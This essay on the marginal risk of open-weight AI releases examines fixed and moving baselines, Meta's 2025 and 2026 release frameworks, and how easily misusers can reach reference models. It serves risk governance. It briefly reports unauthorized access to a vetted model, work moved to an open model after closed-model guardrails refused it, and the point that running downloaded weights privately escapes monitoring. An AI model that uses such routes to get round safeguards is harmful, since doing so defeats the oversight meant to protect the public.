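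For Heron, the report would give 16 additional successful attacks relative to a fixed baseline and none relative to a moving one. From the two figures together, readers can see that attackers are much better off than they used to be and that withholding Heron would not change this. A reader given only the zero would not see how far the risk has already risen, and one given only the 16 might wrongly think that withholding Heron would prevent 16 attacks.

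The extra work should be manageable, at least for capability tests. Open-weight models from 2023 still run, so a developer can run new tests on both them and current models. This reproduces some of the tools available then but not the people who used them, so developers would still need historical data or expert estimates to turn capability into risk. They could share this work, because every release can use the same fixed baseline for a given hazard domain.

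Reporting both figures would not settle what to do when one is low and the other is high. A developer that wants to publish will emphasise the low figure, and its critics the high one. As strong open-weight models accumulate, the two figures will probably conflict in this way for most releases that do not lead the field. Developers would need to decide beforehand what a high fixed-baseline result requires of them, such as an outside review or a delay.

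The recommendation to prepare for unacceptable aggregate risk is also harder to follow with open weights. Nobody can add safeguards to downloaded copies, so the only ways to prepare are to improve defences elsewhere and to be willing to stop publishing weights before the total risk gets too high.

### A limit on the total

Some proposals address total risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) observes that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies, while society accepts risk from all of them together. It sees standardised practices as a way to improve oversight of how these risks interact. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes risk budgets with continual monitoring, but the budgets apply to the components of one AI system. To extend them to all public models, someone would have to divide a budget among competitors.

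Koessler and colleagues describe a simpler version of this problem in the US aerospace industry. Launch operators once had separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. These were later replaced by a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same. The problem is simpler there because one operator can manage all the hazards of its own launch, whereas no AI developer can manage the risk from everyone else's models.

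If society set a limit of 0.20% a year, the first seven of the twelve releases above would bring the chance to 0.195%. The eighth developer would have to stop because its release would add 0.02 points, even though the first seven had together added 0.095. This rewards developers for publishing early. Dividing the available 0.10 points equally among the twelve developers would be fairer, but each share would be about 0.008 points, too small for even the first release.

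Regular reviews could help, depending on what the reviewers do. The Frontier Model Forum says companies can periodically update their thresholds to reflect changes in overall risk and in society's tolerance for it. If each annual update makes the current risk level the new baseline, risk creep continues. At twelve releases a year, each raising the risk by a tenth, the original 0.10% would reach about 3.1% after three years, even if every annual review found that developers had respected their allowances. Reviewers should therefore keep the original baseline for comparison and publicly justify any decision to tolerate more risk.

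The length of the interval also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period may suit companies' business cycle, but warn that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A yearly estimate could therefore miss a project that a newly released model had already made possible. Twelve more models could also be released before an annual review, so a large jump in the capability of downloadable models should trigger an earlier one.

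Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk. Risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to enforce a figure like 0.20%. Until they are, regulators could set a limit on hacking skill, somewhere above the 2023 baseline, and require a public decision before anyone releases a downloadable model that exceeds it.

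## How Meta's framework sets its baseline

Since February 2025, a written framework has governed when Meta may release open-weight models. The first version tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model could hardly do if a rival had already published an equally dangerous one. Meta replaced this standard in April 2026, but the new version still contains several baselines, which can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

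### The clauses of 2025

The first version of Meta's framework, the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. It relied on comparisons with existing technology, including to determine which models it covered.

According to its opening section, the framework applied to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the definitions at the end included only models that "exceed" them. The second wording leaves out a model that equals the best existing one, so no risk threshold would apply to it. Under either wording, the baseline rises whenever any company releases a stronger model. Both wordings also refer to capabilities in general, so a model that trailed the leaders overall but was unusually good at hacking might not have been covered.

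Meta then considered only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new". An outcome was net new if nobody could currently bring it about at that scale, with that kind of attacker or for that cost, using "existing tools and resources". Meta did not say whether other companies' models counted as tools. If they did, a rival's release could take an outcome out of the framework, because Meta said it might remove outcomes that no longer met the four criteria.

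Suppose that in January nobody can run a certain large fraud for less than $100,000. If a Meta model could do it for $10,000, the $10,000 fraud would be net new, and the model would have to pass the framework's tests for it. If a rival then published a model with the same ability in March, the fraud would no longer be net new, and by April the Meta model could skip those tests.

For each outcome that remained, Meta wrote threat scenarios describing how someone might use a model to cause it. The worst rating, critical, applied to a model that would uniquely enable a scenario. Meta defined such a model as an essential controlling factor and added that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". As in the asbestos example, this is a but-for test, so if either of two models could enable the scenario, neither is essential.

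A model was high risk if it gave significant uplift toward a scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out. Meta would not release a high-risk model unless it could first reduce the risk to moderate. A model that gave no significant uplift was moderate risk, and Meta could release it.

The amount of uplift depends on what people have without the new model. Meta defined an uplift study as an experiment with a control group that has only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models", so the baseline changes as those resources change.

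The hacking and fraud scenarios also used the price of criminal services as a yardstick. An automated attack could qualify if it cost significantly less than services on the black market. But AI can lower those prices. If gangs run a rival's open-weight model and pass on the savings, black-market prices fall, and a new model that costs the same to use as the rival's no longer looks cheap.

### How a rival's model could clear a release

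Suppose a rival has published a model that enables one of these scenarios, and Meta has built one that does so equally well. The outcome may no longer be net new. Even if it is still net new, Meta's model does not uniquely enable the scenario, so its risk isn't critical. People in an uplift study do no better with Meta's model than with the rival's, so its risk isn't high either. The framework therefore allows Meta to publish the model without asking whether the rival should have published its own.

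The ratings also had a gap that could favour the more dangerous of two models. The high rating covered only models that did not enable anyone to carry out a scenario, so a model that enabled a whole attack, but not uniquely, was by definition neither critical nor high. Yet a model that gave significant new help with only part of the attack was rated high, and Meta would have held it back.

One step in Meta's reasoning seems to overlook rival models. Meta described each threat scenario as an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. It concluded that if its model did not uniquely enable that part, nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe, "because this essential part is still a barrier". That follows only if no other model enables the part. If a rival's model already does, the barrier is gone and attackers can use either one. Perhaps Meta was thinking of a model well ahead of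 all others, which would uniquely enable any scenario it enabled.

Meta defended its approach by arguing that judging a model by its dangerous capabilities alone can overstate its risk, so developers should ask whether the model would enable harm. This is fair when attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But the phrase "existing AI models" could also include a closed model that few attackers can use, or an open-weight model published the week before.

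It is unclear how far Meta would have taken the argument. Meta considered the science of evaluation too weak to support numerical limits on uplift and left the final judgement to senior decision-makers, who could have been stricter than the wording required. The objection is to what the framework's text allowed, and it isn't evidence that Meta ever approved a dangerous model this way.

### What changed in April 2026

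Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of the company's framework. It adds loss of control as a hazard domain and replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the main standard. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. Two models can both be material factors, just as five mines could each be a material factor in one worker's illness, so the existence of an equally dangerous rival no longer determines whether a model meets the standard.

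| Rating | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. Meta stops development until it finds adequate safeguards. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk. Meta continues only with safeguards. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario. Meta does not release it. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta deploys the model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. |
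| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | The model gives no significant uplift. Meta may release it. | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Meta may deploy it. |

Meta kept the phrase "uniquely enable" in its critical rating but dropped the sentence about whether the scenario would occur without the particular model. A rival's model could therefore still lower a rating from critical to high. This affects how tightly Meta restricts access to its own model during development, but it makes little difference to publication, because under either rating Meta must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

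An outcome is now net new if people cannot bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The availability of a rival's language model no longer stops an outcome from counting as net new. The baseline depends on the type of technology rather than a date, so it may rise as ordinary tools improve. It is harder to classify tools that AI helped to create. A hacking program that someone wrote with a language model last year runs today without any AI, so it might count as an existing tool.

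Meta also changed which models the framework covers. A model now counts as frontier if it is likely to be more capable, in any of the hazard domains, than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also counts if its training took at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. And it counts if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta doesn't say whether that earlier model can be another company's. If it can, a rival's dangerous model would bring Meta's matching model under the framework, whereas in 2025 the rival's model might have helped keep Meta's out.

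Meta made the comparison stricter but relaxed the consequences of a bad rating. It changed the measure for a critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and the measure for a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change may be smaller than the change in wording, because the 2025 version also called for Meta to try to bring dangerous models down to moderate. Even so, a decision to publish now depends less on what rivals have done and more on whether Meta's safeguards work.

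For hacking, Meta has added tests that mostly don't depend on what other models can do. The first tests are simple challenges, such as breaking into a single poorly defended machine. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, is rated moderate or lower. One that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high until it has taken harder tests. The high rating is confirmed if, for example, the model completes one realistic attack on a corporate-scale network without setting off an alert, or produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. Either result would make a Meta model high risk even if published models could do the same.

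### Several baselines in one document

The net-new test excludes all general-purpose AI from the baseline, but other clauses of the 2026 version do not. The hacking and fraud scenarios depend on whether an attack becomes significantly cheaper or faster than is feasible "within the ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities". This phrase most naturally describes a world where attackers lack cutting-edge models but still have older, weaker ones.

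A stricter reading gives a different result, because Meta defines Frontier AI as a highly capable model "that we are developing for deployment", which covers only Meta's own models. The scenarios would then compare a Meta model with a world that lacks Meta's new models but has everyone else's. Meta probably did not intend this, since it would bring back the moving baseline it had just removed from the net-new test.

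Meta left the definition of an uplift study as it was, so the control group still has existing AI models.

These clauses can diverge widely. Suppose an attack costs $200,000 without general-purpose AI, $120,000 with older models, and $20,000 with either a rival's latest model or Meta's new one.

| Clause | What attackers have in the baseline | Cost in the baseline | Saving from Meta's model |
|---|---|---|---|
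| Net new | No general-purpose AI | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| Hacking scenario, natural reading | Older models only | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Hacking scenario, using Meta's definition of Frontier AI | Every model except Meta's new ones | $20,000 | $0 |
| Uplift study | Existing AI models | $20,000 | $0 |

The attack becomes much cheaper on the first two comparisons and no cheaper on the last two. Meta does not say which clause takes precedence. For hacking, the tests with absolute thresholds would probably determine the outcome, and an uplift study is only one of several kinds of evidence Meta may collect.

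The baseline for biology is less certain, because Meta doesn't name one in its biological scenarios. One scenario concerns whether small groups with low or moderate skills could acquire enough scientific ability to complete complex chemical or biological work. Meta compares test results with expert performance where it can, which suggests an absolute standard. But it also designs its evaluations to detect "a material increase in risk", which has to be measured against some baseline.

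Suppose 5 in 100 novices complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and 30 in 100 complete it with either the rival's model or Meta's. If a study's control group has the rival's model, the study will find no uplift from Meta's. Adding a third group with the internet but no AI would also show the 25-point increase over the internet alone. Without that group, the study cannot show how much AI has already helped.

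Some of the hacking and fraud tests also depend on what attackers currently find difficult. In one, Meta checks whether the model can automate a step that is "a current bottleneck" for attackers, and for fraud it looks for the largest bottlenecks that AI might remove. Once a rival's model has removed a bottleneck, testers who follow this wording may stop checking whether Meta's model can remove it too.

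### The reference class

In both versions, Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models for each new model. It uses this class mainly to plan its testing, rather than as the reference model in a marginal-risk claim.

Meta begins with the new model's expected features, including its capabilities, the kinds of data it will handle, its intended uses and benefits, and the computing power it will need. The 2026 version of the framework adds the planned form of release, such as closed or open. Meta compares these features with those of its own and other companies' models to find the closest matches, then tracks the new model against them during development. If, for example, those models average 40% on a hacking test and the new model reaches 60% halfway through training, Meta has a reason to run more thorough tests.

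In 2025, Meta also said its choice of safeguards would take into account "the mitigations that have been applied to existing models in the same class". If competitors protected their models poorly, this might have supported Meta doing the same. The 2026 version of the framework drops that wording, though Meta still uses the class to judge which available safeguards might apply.

In the 2026 version, Meta also promises to evaluate the models in this class and publish the results in its preparedness reports, which explain its risk assessments and deployment decisions. The results are meant "to provide comparative context" and cover capabilities, refusals and tendencies such as deceiving users. Meta does not say that doing no better than its class makes a model acceptable.

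Meta's framework does not say which models may belong to the reference class. It has no rules about licences, the country in which a hosted model runs, a model's age or the strength of a rival's safeguards. The closest it comes to a rule about access is considering the planned form of deployment, which might lead Meta to compare an open release mainly with other open-weight models but does not require it to. The framework also does not require models in the class to have acceptable risk themselves, whereas the EU Code requires this of a safe reference model.

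These omissions matter little as long as the class only guides testing, but they would matter a lot if Meta or a reader of one of its reports used the same scores to argue that a release adds no risk.

The class of reference models can also become outdated. Meta appears to choose it early, when it can only anticipate the new model's capabilities. This makes it harder to pick flattering comparisons after seeing the results. But if strong open-weight models continue to appear every month, as they did in summer 2026, a class chosen six months before a release could miss half a dozen of them. Meta says it uses the class throughout development but doesn't say when it must update the class.

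### One open release under both versions

Suppose Meta had built Heron and wanted to publish its weights, and the attack in the earlier example was serious enough to be one of Meta's threat scenarios. Cedar is still a rival's three-week-old open-weight model. As before, 20 in 100 attackers would succeed with Heron, 20 with Cedar, and 4 without either model.

| Question | 2025 version | 2026 version |
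|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover Heron? | Yes under the opening section, no under the definitions | Yes, for example if Heron is more capable than Meta's earlier models in a hazard domain |
| Is the outcome net new? | No, if Cedar counts as an existing tool | Yes, because attackers cannot reach this scale without general-purpose AI |
| Does Heron meet the main standard for danger? | No, because the attacks would happen without it | Yes, because it is a material factor in any attack that uses it |
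| What would an uplift study find? | No uplift over Cedar | No uplift over Cedar |
| What is the rating? | Moderate | High, unless Meta lets the uplift study decide |
| May Meta publish the weights? | Yes | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |

If Cedar did not exist, Heron alone would make attacks on this scale possible, so under the 2025 version Meta would rate it critical or high and keep the weights private. A rival's release three weeks earlier therefore turns a model that Meta must withhold into one that it may publish. Under the 2026 version, Cedar can lower Heron's rating only from critical to high, and the condition for publication stays the same.

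That condition is hard for an open release to meet. Meta says that when it tests safeguards for published weights, it will consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. It also promises to train such models in the hazardous domains itself to estimate their maximum capabilities. In the 2025 version, Meta mentioned tools that attackers might add to a model but made no such promise about further training. Suppose Heron's refusals cut successful attacks from 20 to 5, and fine-tuning brings them back to 20. Meta could perhaps offer Heron through a monitored service, but it could not publish the weights.

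How demanding the condition is depends on what Meta accepts as proof. As an example for biology, Meta requires a model to respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when testers use typical attack methods. A model that just met the second figure would give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack. Meta says it may raise these figures where the deployment increases the risk, as publishing weights surely does.

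A rival's model can still affect the decision at this stage, because Meta considers evaluations and reported incidents from "other relevant models" when it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. If Cedar had caused no reported incidents, Meta might find that reassuring, even after only three weeks.

Meta's framework makes a model's own contribution the main standard, so Meta has accepted, at least on paper, that it may sometimes hold back a release that would have done no additional harm.

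### Meta's releases since April 2026

When Meta announced the 2026 version of its framework, it said its new reports would explain each deployment decision. In the reports for its Muse Spark models, comparisons with rivals seem to have served mostly as context.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers Muse Spark, the first of these models. Meta deployed it in its own assistant, Meta AI, because it found the remaining risks of that deployment acceptable. In June, Meta followed it with a version that uses several AI agents to reason for longer. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* compares this version with other model families of similar capability, but the most important comparison is with the original Muse Spark. The main finding is that the new version stays within the same risk thresholds as the original.

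The July release is the most informative. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that Meta could not rule out a high rating before safeguards for either chemical and biological risks or cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of the framework, Meta might have argued that other companies' models were equally capable. Instead, it justified the release by its safeguards, as the 2026 version requires. This was easier for a hosted model than it would have been for an open release.

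Meta's first open-weight release in the series, on 10 August, was Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with a permissive licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it to reproduce the larger model's abilities. Meta compared it with two open-weight models of about the same size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. According to Qubrid's *Muse Glimmer benchmarks*, Muse Glimmer led on 12 of 22 measures.

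That comparison helps a company choose a model but is of little use for judging marginal risk. Attackers who can run a larger model have no reason to limit themselves to this size class, so the best open-weight model of any size would be a better reference. According to NVIDIA, Meta also reported chemical and biological benchmarks for Glimmer, which are more relevant to marginal risk. Glimmer may not have needed a preparedness report, since a small model distilled from a stronger one is unlikely to meet Meta's definition of frontier.

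The larger release came on 15 October, when Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model under a licence with limited commercial terms. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had previously offered only as a closed model. It was no longer Meta's best model, as Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) had reported a newer family of models three days earlier.

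Meta featured rival models prominently in its public case for opening the weights. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, considered open releases critical to challenging Chinese open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. This argument is about competition, and Meta did not extend it to marginal risk. The safety section of its October announcement names no other model and states that Muse Spark Open had additional safety training and "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

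A moving baseline has to include both Chinese and American models, because attackers can download either just as easily. A claim to be the most capable *US* open-weight model therefore doesn't replace a safety comparison. GLM-5.3 would have been an obvious reference model for hacking, though perhaps not for biology.

Without such a comparison, the safety case depends on Meta's thresholds and on safeguards that users can remove. If Muse Spark 1.2 is at least as capable as version 1.1, Meta probably could not rule out a high rating for it before safeguards either. Additional safety training may have reduced the risk, but only if it withstands attempts to remove it through further training. Meta encourages developers in the same announcement to customise the model with further training, as is normal for an open release.

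Meta attributes the October decision to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name that differs from the title of the April version. Only the name may have changed, but it is also possible that the April clauses did not govern this release. Under those clauses, Meta would update a preparedness report when a closed model became open. In October, it linked to detailed results in the model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Outsiders could therefore examine that report only after the release, too late for any fault they found to stop it.

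## Whether misusers can really obtain the cited model

A rival's model lowers the marginal risk of a release only if the people who would misuse the release could use the rival's model instead. The Heron example assumed every attacker could use Cedar, the three-week-old open-weight model, because anyone could download it. But some attackers will never have heard of Cedar, and others won't be able to run it.

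Suppose that only 60 of the 100 attackers could find Cedar and get it working, and that after Heron's release 90 could use one model or the other. The two models are equally capable, so each of the 30 additional attackers goes from a 4% chance of success to a 20% chance:

Added successes = additional attackers reached × (success rate with a capable model − success rate without one) = 30 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 4.8

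Heron's developer could prove perfect capability parity here and still be wrong to report that its release adds nothing.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model that is available, because someone has released it, and one that is accessible, because people have what they need to use it. It divides access into resourcing (the hardware and money needed to run a model), technical usability (interfaces, programming tools and the ability to adapt the model) and utility, which includes the quality of the documentation. The framework covers benefits as well as risks, and the same obstacles often affect both, as when a model is too large to run on either a university's computers or an amateur hacker's.

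### Knowing about the model and switching to it

Williams and colleagues list conditions under which misuse would stay the same after a company weakened its safeguards to match a competitor's. Misusers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from combining models. The last condition depends more on capability than on access. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions "questionable", and both apply equally to a developer that publishes weights because a rival already has.

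Misusers may not realise that a model could help them, perhaps because nobody has written about its dangerous capabilities. They may also stay with a famous model that is less capable. If a famous developer then releases a model as dangerous as the obscure reference model, these people get better help without looking for it.

The strongest open models are well known to people who follow AI. The US government's AI testing centre announced that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026 (CAISI, 2026). Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists the newer model's hacking scores beside those of its rivals. A skilled criminal group very likely knows about both models, but someone who has only used ChatGPT may not, and such people probably depend most on a model's help.

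Publicity can also give someone the idea of using AI for an attack. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, suggests that if models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, the number of deaths may depend heavily on how prominent the idea is among potential terrorists. A few widely reported incidents could inspire more. If publicity around Heron led 10 more people to attempt the attack, and 20% of them succeeded, Heron would add 2 successes even if everyone already had Cedar.

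Greenblatt also estimates that open-weight models of this kind would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, and calls the figure quite uncertain. It can't be used as the marginal risk of a second such release, because the baseline is a world with no such open models and with good safeguards on closed models.

Williams and colleagues think switching models is probably easy in most cases, but harder for someone moving from a closed model to an open one, who may need more computing power and technical skill. Services that offer many developers' models through one account make switching easier. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a model called Ox Alpha quickly became popular on one of these services, OpenRouter, with users who switched to it without knowing who made it. Z.AI later revealed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3.

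Even so, small obstacles may prevent a fair amount of harm. Greenblatt guesses, without data, that removing dangerous virology material from training data could cut the risk from open models to a half or a third, partly by making them more annoying to use for terrorism, although a determined person could undo the measure. If annoyance does protect people that much, a second release that is easier to use could remove some of that protection.

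### What a licence changes

Criminals can ignore a licence, but the companies that host models, build apps around them or add support for them to popular software usually can't. Their work determines whether a misuser finds a ready-made version or has to set up the model themselves.

GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which lets anyone run, fine-tune and adapt the model. The one added condition, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, is that a company that sells access to models must pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use if its group has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months. Z.AI decides what the review involves. The condition will probably affect the largest cloud companies and hardly anyone else. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Z.AI's Li Zixuan confirming that other organisations may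 use the model commercially without a review.

The licence has probably not made GLM-5.3 much harder to find. Its model card showed 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The download count overstates the number of people, since one user or automated system can download the files many times. The compressed versions matter more, because they need less hardware and misusers don't have to compress the model themselves.

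A research-only licence could have a larger effect, even if attackers ignore it, because it can deter commercial hosts and app makers from offering the model. In the Heron example, the calculation assumed that all 100 attackers could use Birch, a weaker open-weight model with such a licence. Suppose instead that only 40 attackers manage to run Birch because hosts and app makers avoid it, while Heron's permissive licence attracts enough of them for all 100 to use Heron. Without Heron, there would be 40 × 0.14 + 60 × 0.04 = 8 successful attacks. Heron would then add 12, twice the original estimate of 6.

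### Access to Mythos and GLM-5.3

Downloadable weights, public services, vetted access and unreleased models give misusers very different opportunities. A high test score may be a poor guide to who can use a model, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos models show. Only about 200 organisations had access to them in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The current version is still limited to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so an ordinary criminal cannot simply sign up. Anthropic also keeps these organisations' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

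Vetting did fail at least once. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and the group had reportedly not used the model for cybersecurity. A vetted model therefore deserves a small weight in the baseline rather than none, mostly for misusers who are skilled or well connected. The weight should be small because the reported access involved only a handful of people, while anyone with an internet connection can download open weights.

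Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the restriction was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. An equally capable open-weight model released in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out, would have ended that head start.

The same post describes an even narrower form of access, in which customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest patches but cannot give the model instructions directly. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind. Hundreds of companies could benefit from Mythos in this way without attackers gaining any more access to it.

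Two reference models can also share one set of weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable is available to the public and has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's results table labels the 76.3% score on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, as a Mythos score. A developer that cited this score as evidence of help already available to the public would be citing the wrong product.

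Comparisons can easily confuse a publicly available model with a restricted one. GLM-5.3's model card attributes a score of 83.8% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, to Fable 5, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the same score to Mythos 5. The difference hardly matters for a ranking of capabilities, but it matters a great deal for marginal risk, because the public could use Fable 5 and only a few organisations could use Mythos 5.

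Z.AI's restrictions on GLM-5.3 were temporary. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and sold access through its own service, with coding subscriptions starting at $18 a month. It reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on 28 August. Z.AI acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

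GLM-5.3 was therefore a much weaker reference on 20 August than on 28 August, though its capabilities were presumably much the same. A rival that published an equally capable model on the 20th would have given everyone those exploit skills eight days earlier. Those eight days matter because nobody outside Z.AI could be sure on the 20th that the release would go ahead.

### Where the model runs

A model called Chinese or American because of its developer's nationality may be served from another country, and copies of its weights may be anywhere.

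| Where the model runs | Who can monitor its use | Who can cut off a user | Who can compel records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, sometimes on its government's orders; other governments can block the service locally | Authorities with power over the developer or its servers |
| Another company's service | That company | That company, or a government with power over it | Authorities where that company operates |
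| Rented hardware | The cloud company knows its customer but usually doesn't read the prompts | The cloud company | Authorities over the cloud company, mainly for account and payment records |
| The user's own machine | Nobody | Nobody, short of seizing the machine | Whoever seizes the machine, if it kept any records |

An open-weight model can be in all four places at once. DeepSeek stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). An Australian who downloads one of DeepSeek's models and runs it at home sends nothing to China, and neither the Chinese nor the Australian government can see what that person asks.

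Government restrictions on DeepSeek have done little to keep misusers from using it. Most of the restrictions listed by Insurance Journal apply to officials. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Taiwan, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands introduced similar bans for the public sector. Other measures affected the public. Italy blocked the app in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads in mid-February but allowed the service back at the end of April. Germany asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.

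The United States went further in one respect. An order from late July 2026 bars DeepSeek from most civilian federal agencies. It was made public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) reports that agencies must remove both DeepSeek's models and technology developed with them. But Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that private computers and personal use are unaffected, and that products other companies have built on the models are hard to track. If a government struggles to find DeepSeek's models on its own systems, it is unlikely to find them on a criminal's computer.

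These governments were mainly worried about data security and Chinese influence, so judging their bans as measures against misuse would be unfair. Still, a developer cannot use the bans as a reason to drop DeepSeek's models from the baseline.

A foreign service should count as available if the misusers in question can open an account and get harmful help from it. Payment requirements, language barriers and identity checks will stop some of them. Others may prefer a foreign service because police at home cannot easily obtain its records. A government's hackers, however, have good reason to run downloaded weights instead, since a rival state might read their requests to a foreign service.

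A government order can also make a closed model unavailable worldwide. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (statement quoted in Willison 2026). For almost three weeks, a developer that had cited Fable 5 as its reference would have had to fall back on a weaker model. No government could have switched off GLM-5.2, whose weights came out during those weeks.

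Limits on the export of open-weight models would have a milder effect. Popa reported that Beijing was weighing restrictions on overseas access in July 2026. Such restrictions could close hosted services to foreigners and stop future releases, but GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's published models would remain in the baseline because copies are already circulating.

### What it costs to run

Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running DeepSeek's V3 model locally took eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of servers. GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. Solaiman and colleagues suggest allowing about 20% more memory to run a model, so GLM-5.3 would need roughly 900 gigabytes and a similar set of eight chips.

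Compression lowers the cost. Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3, which would fit on two H200 chips costing about $64,000 at the same prices. Solaiman and colleagues warn that compression can make a model perform worse, so someone with the cheapest version may not get the capability shown in published scores.

These prices are beyond the means of most individuals but few organised criminals. But a misuser can also pay per use for a hosted model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports an average cost of $0.68 per task on a set of general benchmarks. At that rate, $256,000 would buy about 376,000 tasks. For most misusers, the main reason to own the hardware is to avoid monitoring and bans.

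According to the same article, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that is equally capable by that index, costs $0.84 per task. A saving of 16 cents per task is unlikely to lead anyone to start hacking, but it could matter to a group that automates attacks on thousands of targets. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported a larger difference between open and closed models, with GLM-5.2 costing roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also reported that security researchers feared advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper.

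A change in hardware requirements can matter more than a change in price. The single chip that the larger gpt-oss model needs cost about $25,000 in early 2025, a tenth of the price of the eight H200s. If two models have the same dangerous capability and one runs on hardware that costs a tenth as much, many more people can use that one privately.

### Which models misusers choose

There is little evidence on which models misusers use. Solaiman and colleagues cite cases of people consulting popular chatbots while planning terrorist attacks, and of others using early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code. They also describe apps with a simple interface to an image model, which people, including minors, have used to make sexual images of others without consent. In all these cases, people chose something familiar or easy to use.

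More capable attackers may choose differently. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. This is only suggestive evidence that such attackers prefer open-weight models, because an agent is software that directs a model through a series of steps, and Axios did not say which model the attackers had used.

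According to Axios, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after the guardrails on leading American models had blocked the work. Refusals probably give criminals the same motive to use an open model.

The published cases are also skewed toward closed models, whose operators can search their records for misuse and report what they find. No operator has such records when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine, so closed models would dominate the known cases even if misusers chose both kinds equally often. Investigators could correct some of this bias by recording which model they find on seized computers.

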